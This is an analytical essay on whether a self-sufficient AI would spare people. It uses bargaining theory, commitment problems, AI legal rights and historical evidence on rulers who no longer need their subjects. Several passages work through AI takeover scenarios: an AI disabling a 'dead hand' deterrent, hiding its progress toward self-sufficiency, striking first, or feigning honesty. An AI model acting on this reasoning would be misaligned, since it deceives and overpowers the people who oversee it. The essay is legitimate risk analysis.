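Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent indifferent to a region will use it if doing so yields a surplus worth having elsewhere. Whether the agent would instead leave people's surroundings alone depends on how resources work in their model. At each step, the agent divides its resources, which can include technology as well as energy and matter, among the regions of the world. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its action then changes the region and returns some resources, which may be more or less than it put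 in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses. The plan must also be compatible with what the agent is doing elsewhere, so it can use only resources that would otherwise be idle. An indifferent agent never lowers its score by adding such a plan.

For example, suppose an agent has ten machines and its best plan elsewhere uses eight. It sends the two idle ones to the region where people live, where they clear the land and build five more from local materials. If the agent can use those five to improve its score elsewhere, it will not leave the region alone. It might also be able to get machines by trading with the people there. The agent would trade if that brought in six machines, but it would switch to clearing the land if better equipment let it get seven that way.

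The proof no longer applies if the agent needs all ten machines elsewhere, if people would destroy more machines than the region yields, or if the agent already has the highest score it could get, so that five more machines would be useless. In each case the agent might leave the region alone, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would.

It is uncertain how often these conditions would hold in practice. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a different formal framework and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may not predict much.

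Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that an agent may still interfere with the region even if it cares about what happens there. An agent that valued the region only for its trees would have no reason to strip the forests for machine parts, but it might still clear the towns to plant more trees.

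## What could make a self-sufficient AI keep its bargains or spare people?

An AI that could gain more by taking people's land than by trading for it would still have to weigh what it could lose in a fight. Political scientists have a standard model for comparing a fight with a settlement, and applying it to AI gives a rough measure of how much people benefit from an AI's dependence on them.

### What each side would accept instead of fighting

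In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why governments ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. He imagines two people dividing $100. If they fight over it, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning it all. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range.

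Let the prize be worth 1, and let p be the chance that an AI would win a war against people. The war would cost the AI c and cost people k, on the same scale. The AI expects p − c from fighting, and people expect 1 − p − k. Both prefer peace if the AI's share lies between

p − c and p + k

Since fighting always causes some loss, this range is never empty. The result assumes that both sides agree on p, that neither likes to gamble, and that they can divide the prize in any proportion.

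Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would harm it as much as losing 0.1 per cent of the prize. Its expected gain from war is then 98.9 per cent of the prize, so it does better to fight if people insist on more than 1.1 per cent.

Now suppose the AI still needs human work, and a victory would destroy 60 per cent of the prize because that work would be lost. The AI then expects only 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.001, or 0.395, and people can hold out for about 0.6. If victory destroys a fraction d, the most they can hold out for is

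1 − p(1 − d) + c

| Share of the prize that an AI victory would destroy | Most that people can hold out for |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.95 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier example of an AI industry that would lose 95 per cent of its output without people.

These figures are the most people could get, and they might get much less. People would accept almost any terms to avoid a war that could kill everyone. In Fearon's model, a side that can make a final offer leaves the other just enough to prevent a fight. An AI in that position could keep nearly everything even while it needed people, as slaveholders did. To get close to the maximum, people would have to be able to refuse the AI's terms together.

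People could also raise the ceiling without being needed, by making sure that an AI's victory would destroy things it wanted. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy valuable resources if an AI took over. If the system destroyed 30 per cent of the prize, people could hold out for about 0.31. But the AI would have a strong reason to disable the system first, and an accident could set it off.

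### How much does doubt about winning help?

A less confident AI would concede more. If it put its chance of victory at 0.8 instead of 0.99, people could demand 0.2 of the prize even if they did no useful work. An AI would also concede more if extra resources added less and less to its goal, because it would have less to gain from gambling. For example, if the value it gets were the square root of its share, a quarter of the prize would give it half the value. At a 0.99 chance of victory, this would only double the most it would concede, from 0.011 to 0.022 of the prize.

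An AI's doubt about winning a conflict protects people only while the AI remains unsure. It could wait, build more machines and learn more about its opponents until it was more confident.

Uncertainty can also cause war if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning, while people think they have a 30 per cent chance and expect to lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. People will insist on a share of at least 0.2, but the AI will concede no more than 0.011, so no division suits both. Sharing information could settle the disagreement, but each side has reasons to hide its weaknesses and plans. Before their war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. According to Fearon, Japan knew its chances were better than Russia believed, but explaining how it planned to win could have ruined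 the plan.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects this problem to be worse with AI, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work. He is mainly concerned with AI of broadly human ability. A commenter on the paper doubted that bargaining would matter much against anything far stronger, and compared it to ants negotiating with humans. In Fearon's model, this means that the stronger side is almost certain to win (p is almost 1) and would lose almost nothing by fighting. A bargaining range still exists, but even the best deal for the ants within it leaves them with next to nothing.

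### The day the AI stops needing people

Suppose people and an AI make a deal at a time when the AI would lose 60 per cent of the prize by fighting. People get 0.4 of the prize and the AI gets 0.6, more than the 0.395 it expects from war. Then the AI's robots automate the last essential task, and the AI now expects 0.989 from war. No court is strong enough to hold it to the deal. It may not have to fight, because it can demand new terms that leave people with 0.01.

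Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would benefit from a lasting deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and cannot convincingly promise not to. People could foresee this and try to shut the AI down while they were still strong. Suppose the whole future is worth 1, and people have an even chance of shutting the AI down today but would lose 0.2 by trying. Acting today is then worth 0.3 to them. After next year, their chance of success falls to one in 100. If they wait, the most the AI can credibly offer them is everything produced in the coming year, say 5 per cent of the future's value, and about 1 per cent of the rest. That comes to about 0.06, so people do better to act now, even though both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave people 0.4 and the AI 0.6.

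In this situation, people attack because they fear the peace terms they would later have to accept, even if they don't expect the AI to attack. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its progress towards self-sufficiency, or to attack first.

The problem is worst when the two sides are bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The two countries went to war, although both wanted to avoid it. Handing chip factories and robot repair shops to an AI would likewise weaken people's position in every later negotiation.

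Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A slow shift is less likely to cause a war, but people could still gradually lose everything. If the largest share they could hold out for fell from 0.61 to 0.01 over 30 years, they would lose about 0.02 a year. If they would lose 0.2 by going to war, no single year's loss would be worth fighting over.

Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI abilities, which would slow or prevent the shift in power. The AI might also accept a limit, because a rising power can avoid being attacked by giving up some of its new strength, as Fearon notes. For example, it could leave one essential step of chipmaking to people, who would then have to check that it had not secretly learned to do that step itself. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to bargain with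 each other using credible commitments that humans cannot make. But these commitments would not reassure people if only another AI could verify them.

### Could legal rights for AIs make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely. An AI is its owner's property, so a company may switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. An AI that expects this has little to lose by resisting. In their model, people and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

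A treaty against fighting would not solve this, because the winner of a war could destroy any court that might punish it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people would keep a promise never to switch AIs off, since they would have to give something up to keep it and would gain little.

One proposal is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and courts could enforce a bargain of that size. If each such trade is worth 3 units to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, 1,667 trades are worth more to the AI than an attack. The law could also deter AIs that own property by threatening to fine them.

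The model overstates the case for peace by leaving out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so it never reaches 5,000. Discounting matters less if trades are very frequent, because their value would then fall much less from one to the next.

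The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks. In the model, an AI that had already earned 6,000 from trade would therefore lose by attacking, but a real AI could keep its earnings and seize people's as well. A better test is whether all future trade is worth more to the AI than everything people own.

In Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to an open gunfight. The prospect of future encounters does not make them cooperate, because a successful ambush ensures that they never meet again.

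Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade and peace go together. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and a review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. This evidence supports their proposal for the AIs they have in mind, which are roughly as powerful as people, but it is much less relevant to an AI that could remove its trading partners and lose almost nothing.

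They concede that rights for AIs would not protect people who had nothing to offer, and that very powerful AIs may need nothing from us. They hope comparative advantage will delay this, but a self-sufficient AI might gain very little from trade. Their proposal could still help before then, because an AI that can earn what it wants has less reason to fight for it while people can still fight back.

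### Would AIs share their law with people?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether AIs and people live under the same law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares people in a world of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they want low prices and protection from thieves, and care little what their neighbours want from life. People could similarly live on what they owned. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings now and secure property rights later could keep many of our descendants alive.

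A large population of AIs with different goals would probably need property law, since they could not trade or invest if others might take everything they had. That law would protect people only if the AIs used "the same law" with people as they use among themselves. If they seized what people owned, each AI might wonder who would be next, and the weakest would have the most reason to object.

Robbing one group can also hurt others who do business with it. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. The accused merchants' creditors could not recover their loans, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants.

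But AIs could keep property law among themselves and exclude people from it. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South enforced contracts between white citizens while treating enslaved people as property, and slaveholders did not conclude that their own land was at risk. AIs could likewise limit property rights to minds that run on chips, which would threaten no AI. They could avoid the Portuguese problem by paying off AI creditors with some of what they took.

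AIs that seized people's property could lose their own if the seizure led to a general collapse of property law. Suppose 1,000 AIs own 20 units each, people own 100 units in total, and the AIs would divide those 100 equally. Each AI would gain 0.1 units but would lose its 20 if the law collapsed, so the seizure would be worthwhile only if the chance of a collapse were below 0.5 per cent. If the AIs were ten times richer, the chance would have to be below 0.05 per cent. People would therefore be safer as a small part of a very rich economy, but only if the AIs thought that denying people the law's protection carried some risk to their own property. They might see no such risk if a clear rule separated AIs from people.

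Hanson's argument also depends on there being many AIs. One of his readers worried about a single dominant power, which would have no equals to make law with. Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, accepts that people can live peacefully with others who want different things, but points out that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Shared law is a second-best protection, and its protection against human rulers is also uncertain.

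### Would other AIs punish a betrayal?

An AI might keep its word to people because other AIs were watching. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in *Leviathan* (1651) against a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. Hobbes answered that nobody can survive without allies, and that allies will not knowingly accept someone who breaks agreements.

Concern for its reputation would lead an AI to keep its promises to people only if it needs allies and they take a broken promise to people as a warning that it might betray them too. They might not take it that way. European empires often took treaties with one another more seriously than treaties with the peoples they colonised. Concern for reputation can also encourage violence. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight damaging wars so that others will not think them easy to coerce, and an AI might crush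 a small human revolt for the same reason.

Rival AIs could protect people more effectively than onlookers could. A rival might defend people to stop the first AI from getting their land. If this reduced the first AI's chance of victory from 0.99 to 0.7, people could hold out for 0.3 of the land. But the AIs might instead agree to divide the land among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland in the late eighteenth century.

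### What if the AI cares about people slightly?

An AI with no use for people might still have a faint preference for keeping them alive, which would be enough if sparing them meant giving up very little. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that controlled the rest would leave Earth that share if it cared about people's survival even a billionth as much as about everything it could do with all the Sun's energy.

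A self-sufficient AI might spare people because the sunlight they need is a tiny share of what it could collect. This is one of the better reasons for hope, because it doesn't require people to have any power or anything to sell. But people also need fields and cities, which are a much larger share of the AI's resources while it has only the Earth to work with. A patient AI might see leaving these alone as a short delay until it can use resources elsewhere, while an impatient one might not.

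People could also be dangerous if left alone, because they might build another AI. If there were one chance in a million that they would build a rival that took half of everything, sparing them would make the AI lose, on average, 5 × 10⁻⁷ of what it could have had. That is about 1,000 times as much as it would lose by leaving them the sunlight that reaches Earth. The AI could reduce this risk by taking away people's computers and watching them closely, but then they would survive without being free.

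It also matters what the AI cares about. An AI that slightly prefers a world with some humans might be satisfied with a village of 500, and one that slightly dislikes suffering might prefer a world with no people at all. The argument is reassuring only if the AI wants the people who are now alive to have lives they would choose for themselves. Training on human writing might produce such a preference, but nobody has shown that it would, or that the preference would survive as the AI changed.

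### Justice towards the powerless

Philosophers asked what the strong owe the weak long before AI existed. Hobbes thought people had reason to make peace because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is safe until everyone accepts common rules and a ruler to enforce them. He accepted the implication, writing that a man whose power was irresistible would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit.

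In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they can never make us feel their resentment, however badly we treat them. Hume thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will. Our "compassion and kindness" would be their only protection. He thought animals were already in this position. Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans, he wrote, had tempted them to see those peoples in the same way, and to abandon justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

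People would be in the position of Hume's creatures only once they could neither help the AI nor harm it. The AI's self-sufficiency alone would not be enough, because people might still be able to wreck its factories.

David Gauthier developed a modern version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are the limits rational people would accept because everyone benefits when all accept them. His theory is contractarian, which means it bases morality on an agreement. It leaves out those who have nothing to contribute, and Gauthier accepted that this includes animals and some severely disabled people.

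Gauthier also offered a possible answer to the commitment problem. He argued that it can be rational to become the kind of agent that keeps its agreements even when it would gain more by breaking them, because others will then make agreements with it. For example, suppose a fair trade is worth 3 to an AI, cheating is worth 5, and no trade is worth 1. People trade only if they judge the AI honest, and they judge correctly with probability q. An honest AI gets an average of 1 + 2q and a dishonest one gets 5 − 4q, so honesty is the better choice if q is above two-thirds.

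An AI that irreversibly made itself honest while it needed people would keep its bargains even after it stopped needing people. This is the most promising way for a deal to outlast dependence, but people would have to be able to tell an honest AI from one that was pretending. If they could only guess, a dishonest AI would expect to do better than an honest one. The AI would also have to become honest before it was self-sufficient, because afterwards it would gain little from being trusted.

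Many philosophers reject the idea that duties depend on power. A newborn baby can neither help nor harm the adults around it, yet almost everyone thinks killing it would be gravely wrong. Utilitarians say suffering is bad whoever suffers, and followers of Immanuel Kant say every rational being has a dignity that others must respect. The view that duties don't depend on power is a more convincing account of what the strong ought to do than Gauthier's, which has trouble explaining what we owe the baby.

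But the reply protects people only if the AI acts on its duties. Its goals might include acting morally, perhaps because its makers gave it that goal. Or perhaps any sufficiently rational agent comes to care about morality, as some Kantians believe. Bostrom rejects the second possibility in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could understand why killing people was wrong and still have no reason of its own to spare them.

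## Do rulers who no longer need their people still answer to them?

A human ruler who commanded a self-sufficient AI could, like the AI itself, manage without anyone else. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes, work and fight, and those people could demand something in return. If machines met all three needs, people would lose this check on their rulers, even if the machines had no goals of their own.

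### From Hume to robot soldiers

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. The governed are always stronger if they act together, so he concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that their rulers have a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He thought this was true even of tyrants. An Egyptian sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he needed soldiers to do it, and he had to lead them as men with opinions of their own.

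The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) made a similar argument about modern states in *Reflections on Violence*. She distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which depends on weapons. She wrote that governments have always had far better weapons than their people, so further improvements hardly change a rebellion's chances, which depend much more on whether soldiers and police obey. When they stopped obeying in the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, the weapons changed hands within hours.

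Arendt wrote in *On Violence* (1970) that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which might let one man with a button kill anyone he pleased. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, reads this as a warning that AI and drones would greatly help regimes that rely on violence instead of support.

The man with the button would still need people to build, repair and program the robots, and those people would have the same power over him that the soldiers had over the sultan. Arendt's exception would therefore apply fully only if the robots could also maintain and replace themselves.

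### States that could discard their people

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler extended the argument from soldiers to workers. He observed that most people in most states are workers, future workers or the people who raise them. A state with self-copying machines and advanced AI would need none of them, so it could discard anyone, or in principle everyone, and still prosper. Totalitarian states had already killed millions of their own people, even when those states still needed workers. Drexler thought the outcome would depend on whether the state existed to serve its people or to be served by them.

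Binder thinks governments have been accountable partly because they needed citizens' money and military service, and that citizens who supplied neither would lose that leverage. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country funded mainly by resource income rather than by taxes on its people's work.

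Binder also describes how competition with rival countries could push reluctant governments the same way. If automated output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would produce four times as much, and could turn that output into weapons without needing more soldiers. He doesn't think neglect is inevitable, because the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

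Oil might weaken people's hold on their government by making it less dependent on their taxes. Suppose a government spends 100 units a year and gets 80 of them from taxes. If taxpayers protest by withholding half, the government loses 40 units and probably has to negotiate. If it gets 90 units from oil and 10 from taxes, the same protest costs it only 5.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross published a statistical test of this idea in 2001. He gave 113 countries a democracy score from 0 to 10 for the years 1971 to 1997, and checked whether countries that depended more on oil exports had lower scores five years later. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country had been before. Depending on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered the predicted score by about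 1.5 points.

The predicted effect was largest in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its score would fall by 0.93 points within five years. At an average income of $8,000, it would fall by only 0.16.

Exports of food and other crops did not have this effect. Farming employs many people and gives the government little easily collected revenue, so the contrast with oil supports the idea that rulers answer to people they need. Ross's direct test of taxes supports it less strongly, because the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17 per cent when he accounted for the share of government revenue that came from personal and company taxes. Oil money may also help rulers by paying for popular spending, larger security forces, or efforts to stop independent groups from forming.

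Oil countries may also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. One way to deal with this is to compare each country with its own past. When Ross did so, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons with data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. They looked separately at 53 countries that relied on these resources and judged that the resources might have harmed democracy in only eight.

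In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil countries, the difference was fivefold.

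They also criticised how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries. Most had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had moved further in that direction. The 53 might therefore have democratised faster without oil, so judging its effect requires comparing them with countries that lack it.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case, because most of the long record covers years when governments did not have the oil money whose effects were in dispute. Lall supports their conclusion after correcting for gaps in the data. Nationalisation may not be the only explanation for the timing, though. The title of Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) raises the end of the Cold War as another possibility.

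If nationalisation does explain the timing, it matters who receives the money. An automated economy would make a country like a petrostate only if the government controlled the income from the machines. If ten private companies owned all the robots and paid nearly all the tax, the ruler would have to listen to those companies. But in either case, most people would lose the influence they have as taxpayers.

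Later reviews mostly find that oil harms democracy, but not everywhere. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined many studies and found a link that was too large to dismiss but varied considerably between regions and institutions. In Latin America the link may even be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes work by Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

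### What happened when the oil ran down

If oil money frees rulers from their people, losing it should make them more accountable. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this on 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. On their democracy score, converted here to a scale of 0 to 100, Denmark has scored as high as 92 and Saudi Arabia as low as 1, and these 36 countries averaged 37.

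Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic. Many countries without falling oil production also became more democratic in this period, so the researchers measured each country's score against the general trend among oil producers. The table shows the average change 15 years after the peak.

| Countries | Number | Rise in score against the trend |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 9 points |
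| Peaked before 1980 | 14 | 8 points |
| Peaked after 1980 | 22 | 13 points |
| Peaked after 1980, smaller producers | 16 | 14 points |
| Peaked after 1980, larger producers | 6 | 20 points |

The researchers estimated each group separately, so the figures for smaller and larger producers need not average to 13. The rise before 1980 and the difference between larger and smaller producers could each be due to chance.

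In the countries with financial data, government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percentage points of national income after ten years. Protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive. Government violence did not rise in response, and it fell after about ten years.

This is some of the best evidence that rulers become more accountable when they lose independent income. The scores did not start rising before production fell, as they might have if a democratic movement had caused both changes. Some other event that coincided with the peaks could still explain the rise. The improvement was also limited. These countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil, and those whose production peaked after 1980 mostly stopped falling further behind after the peak.

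### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway found its first large oilfield in 1969, 155 years after it adopted its constitution and 56 years after it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. It became one of the world's richest oil producers and remained one of its most democratic countries. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not. Oil reduced democracy in most of the 12 in the long run, but not in those that were already highly democratic, which supports the idea that it matters whether democracy or oil comes first.

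Norway's voters already controlled their government when the oil money arrived. Parliament put much of the money into a national fund, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only about as much as the fund is expected to earn. A minister who wanted to use the money to avoid answering to voters would have needed approval from a parliament those voters had elected.

But Norway's government has always needed its people. It still taxes their wages and purchases heavily and relies on them to run its hospitals, courts and army. Norway shows that good institutions can withstand a large independent income, but it is much weaker evidence that they could survive if the government didn't need its people at all.

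### Conscripts, votes and taxes

In the nineteenth century, railways made it possible to move and supply enormous armies, and governments that wanted them needed millions of ordinary men. Britain introduced conscription in 1916. In 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 and over who had served in the war. It also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. In the United States, campaigners for a lower voting age argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and they won in 1971, during the Vietnam War.

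Governments have often conscripted people without giving them an equal say. Prussia had compulsory military service for a century before the First World War, yet until 1918 it gave more weight to the votes of men who paid more tax. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand, by contrast, gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Military service gave people a strong argument for the vote, but they usually needed an organised movement to win it.

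Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found clearer evidence of an effect on taxes. In a 2012 study of 19 countries from 1816 to 2000, they compared changes in inheritance taxes in countries that mobilised mass armies with changes at the same time in countries that did not. Mass mobilisation was associated with much higher taxes on inherited fortunes, while extending the vote seemed to make little difference. Income taxes also rose steeply, with the top rate in the United States going from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

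Governments needed money for these wars, but that doesn't explain why they took so much of it from the rich. Scheve and Stasavage think the main reason was a belief about fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, many people thought it should make the rich give up some of their wealth. The need for soldiers therefore led to higher taxes on the rich partly by changing what voters and politicians considered fair.

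The end of mass armies is a rough test of how governments treat their people once they need fewer soldiers. As weapons became more accurate, many rich countries gave up conscription, including the United States in 1973 and France around the end of the century. None of them took the vote away from the young men they no longer called up. Top tax rates did fall, however. In the United States, the top income tax rate dropped from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, though politicians cut taxes for many other reasons too. People seem to have kept the rights they had won more easily than favourable terms such as high taxes on the rich.

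### When soldiers refuse

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or gain independence between 1900 and 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They argued that large nonviolent campaigns do well partly because they involve people from all parts of society, including friends and relatives of soldiers. Such campaigns were more likely to persuade members of the security forces to change sides, and more likely to win when that happened.

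These are comparisons between campaigns, not experiments. People may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, and soldiers may desert a government because they expect it to fall. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010 had succeeded, although violent campaigns had done worse.

In March 1917, crowds protesting about food shortages and the war filled Petrograd, then the Russian capital. On 11 March soldiers fired on them and killed dozens. The next morning, men of the Volynsky Regiment who had taken part in the shooting refused to go out again and killed their commander. They persuaded regiments in neighbouring barracks to join them, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides. The tsar abdicated three days later.

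In May 1989, China's leaders ordered the army to clear protesters from Beijing. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into the city, and crowds blocked the first columns. But the leaders replaced Xu, who later went to prison, and brought in more units from other parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, troops, including Xu's old army, shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people and perhaps thousands.

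Both governments had men who refused orders, but only in Petrograd did refusal spread faster than commanders could replace them. Robot soldiers would make such a collapse much less likely, because they would have no relatives in the crowd and no reason to listen to other regiments. If one person controlled them all, protesters would have only that person to persuade. Arendt thought Gandhi's nonviolent resistance would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. A ruler as ruthless as Stalin who had an army of machines would not need soldiers willing to carry out the massacre.

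Presidents of democracies also depend on their armies. During the French student revolt of 1968, Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see General Massu. In Arendt's account, he wanted the army's support, not just its obedience, and had to make concessions to get it. A president with robot soldiers would not have had to seek their support or make concessions.

### Rights for people whom nobody needs

Governments also look after many people whose labour they do not need. Rich countries spend around 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. In April 1977, more than 100 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks. They left after the government signed rules banning discrimination against disabled people in programmes that received federal money. Few of the protesters could have hurt the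 economy by refusing to work.

These cases count against the idea that only useful people get rights. But pensioners can vote, and most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The disabled protesters could point to a law Congress had already passed, and other groups brought them food and support. Politicians could not easily ignore people whose relatives, friends and allies they needed. If rulers needed nobody in the country, these groups would have no such allies.

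Rulers in some Gulf states come closer to not needing their people. In Qatar, about nine residents in ten are foreigners, who do most of the work, and citizens pay no tax on their wages. The government gives citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs. But the emir holds most of the political power, and a 2024 referendum ended elections to the advisory council after only one had been held. People whom a ruler doesn't need can still live comfortably, but their comfort depends on the ruler's goodwill or his wish to avoid trouble.

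### Winning rights and keeping them

History suggests that rulers' needs explain how people gained power over them better than how people kept it. Mass armies helped ordinary men demand the vote, and oil-producing states became more accountable when their independent income shrank. But people with strong institutions often kept their rights after one of the reasons rulers needed them had weakened, as Norwegians did after oil was discovered and Americans did after conscription ended.

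Even where rulers clearly needed their people, that need also leaves much about the limits on their power unexplained. Hume noted that an Ottoman sultan could kill any individual but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he liked but would have been in danger if he threatened people's lives. Both rulers needed money and soldiers, but they faced different limits because their subjects had different beliefs about what a ruler was entitled to do. Organisation matters too. Arendt pointed out that slaves always outnumbered their masters, who controlled them by standing together.

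Nobody can measure exactly how much of a ruler's restraint comes from needing people and how much from law, belief and organisation, because these work through one another. A court can rule against a president, but the ruling has an effect only if officials and police carry it out. They may do so because they believe in the law, but their belief restrains the president only while he needs them. If machines could do their jobs, the law would restrain him only if the machines followed it even against his orders.

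No past ruler has been able to do without people entirely. Oil states need soldiers and engineers, slaveholders needed the enslaved and other slaveholders, and even the most isolated dictator needs loyal guards. Every historical case therefore shows what happens when rulers lose one need but keep others. Studies of oil states probably understate the effect of losing every need at once, since even the most independent oil state has to keep its army loyal. Losing this restraint on rulers would matter both in a coup carried out with AI and in a gradual decline of people's influence.

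## Can human institutions still check power once AI does the work?

Three works from 2025 describe how AI could weaken people's ability to check the powerful, whether through a slow loss of influence that nobody plans, neglect by those in power, or a coup.

### A loss of influence that nobody plans

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence their societies not only by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, but also by taking part in economies, cultures and states that cannot run without them. The importance of this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without human participation.

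In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies mostly make things that workers want. Suppose one company replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper and easier to expand. Its rivals have to follow or lose business, and those that have a person check every decision fall behind. As pay shrinks, workers buy a smaller share of what companies make, and companies turn to customers who still have money, including businesses run by AI. Fewer people also train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the change harder to reverse.

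People could lose influence this way even while getting richer. If an economy produces 100 units and people spend 70 of them, they largely decide what it makes. If output grows to 1,000 and people spend 140, they can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent. In a worse case, AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

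Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. An idea that AI systems wrote, selected and passed on to each other would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the same character with little prompting. AI can therefore help to sustain a pattern of behaviour, although people did much of the spreading in this case.

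Governments would need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which would affect rulers in the ways already described. Their laws might also become harder to challenge. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, people might be unable to understand their own rights without asking an AI.

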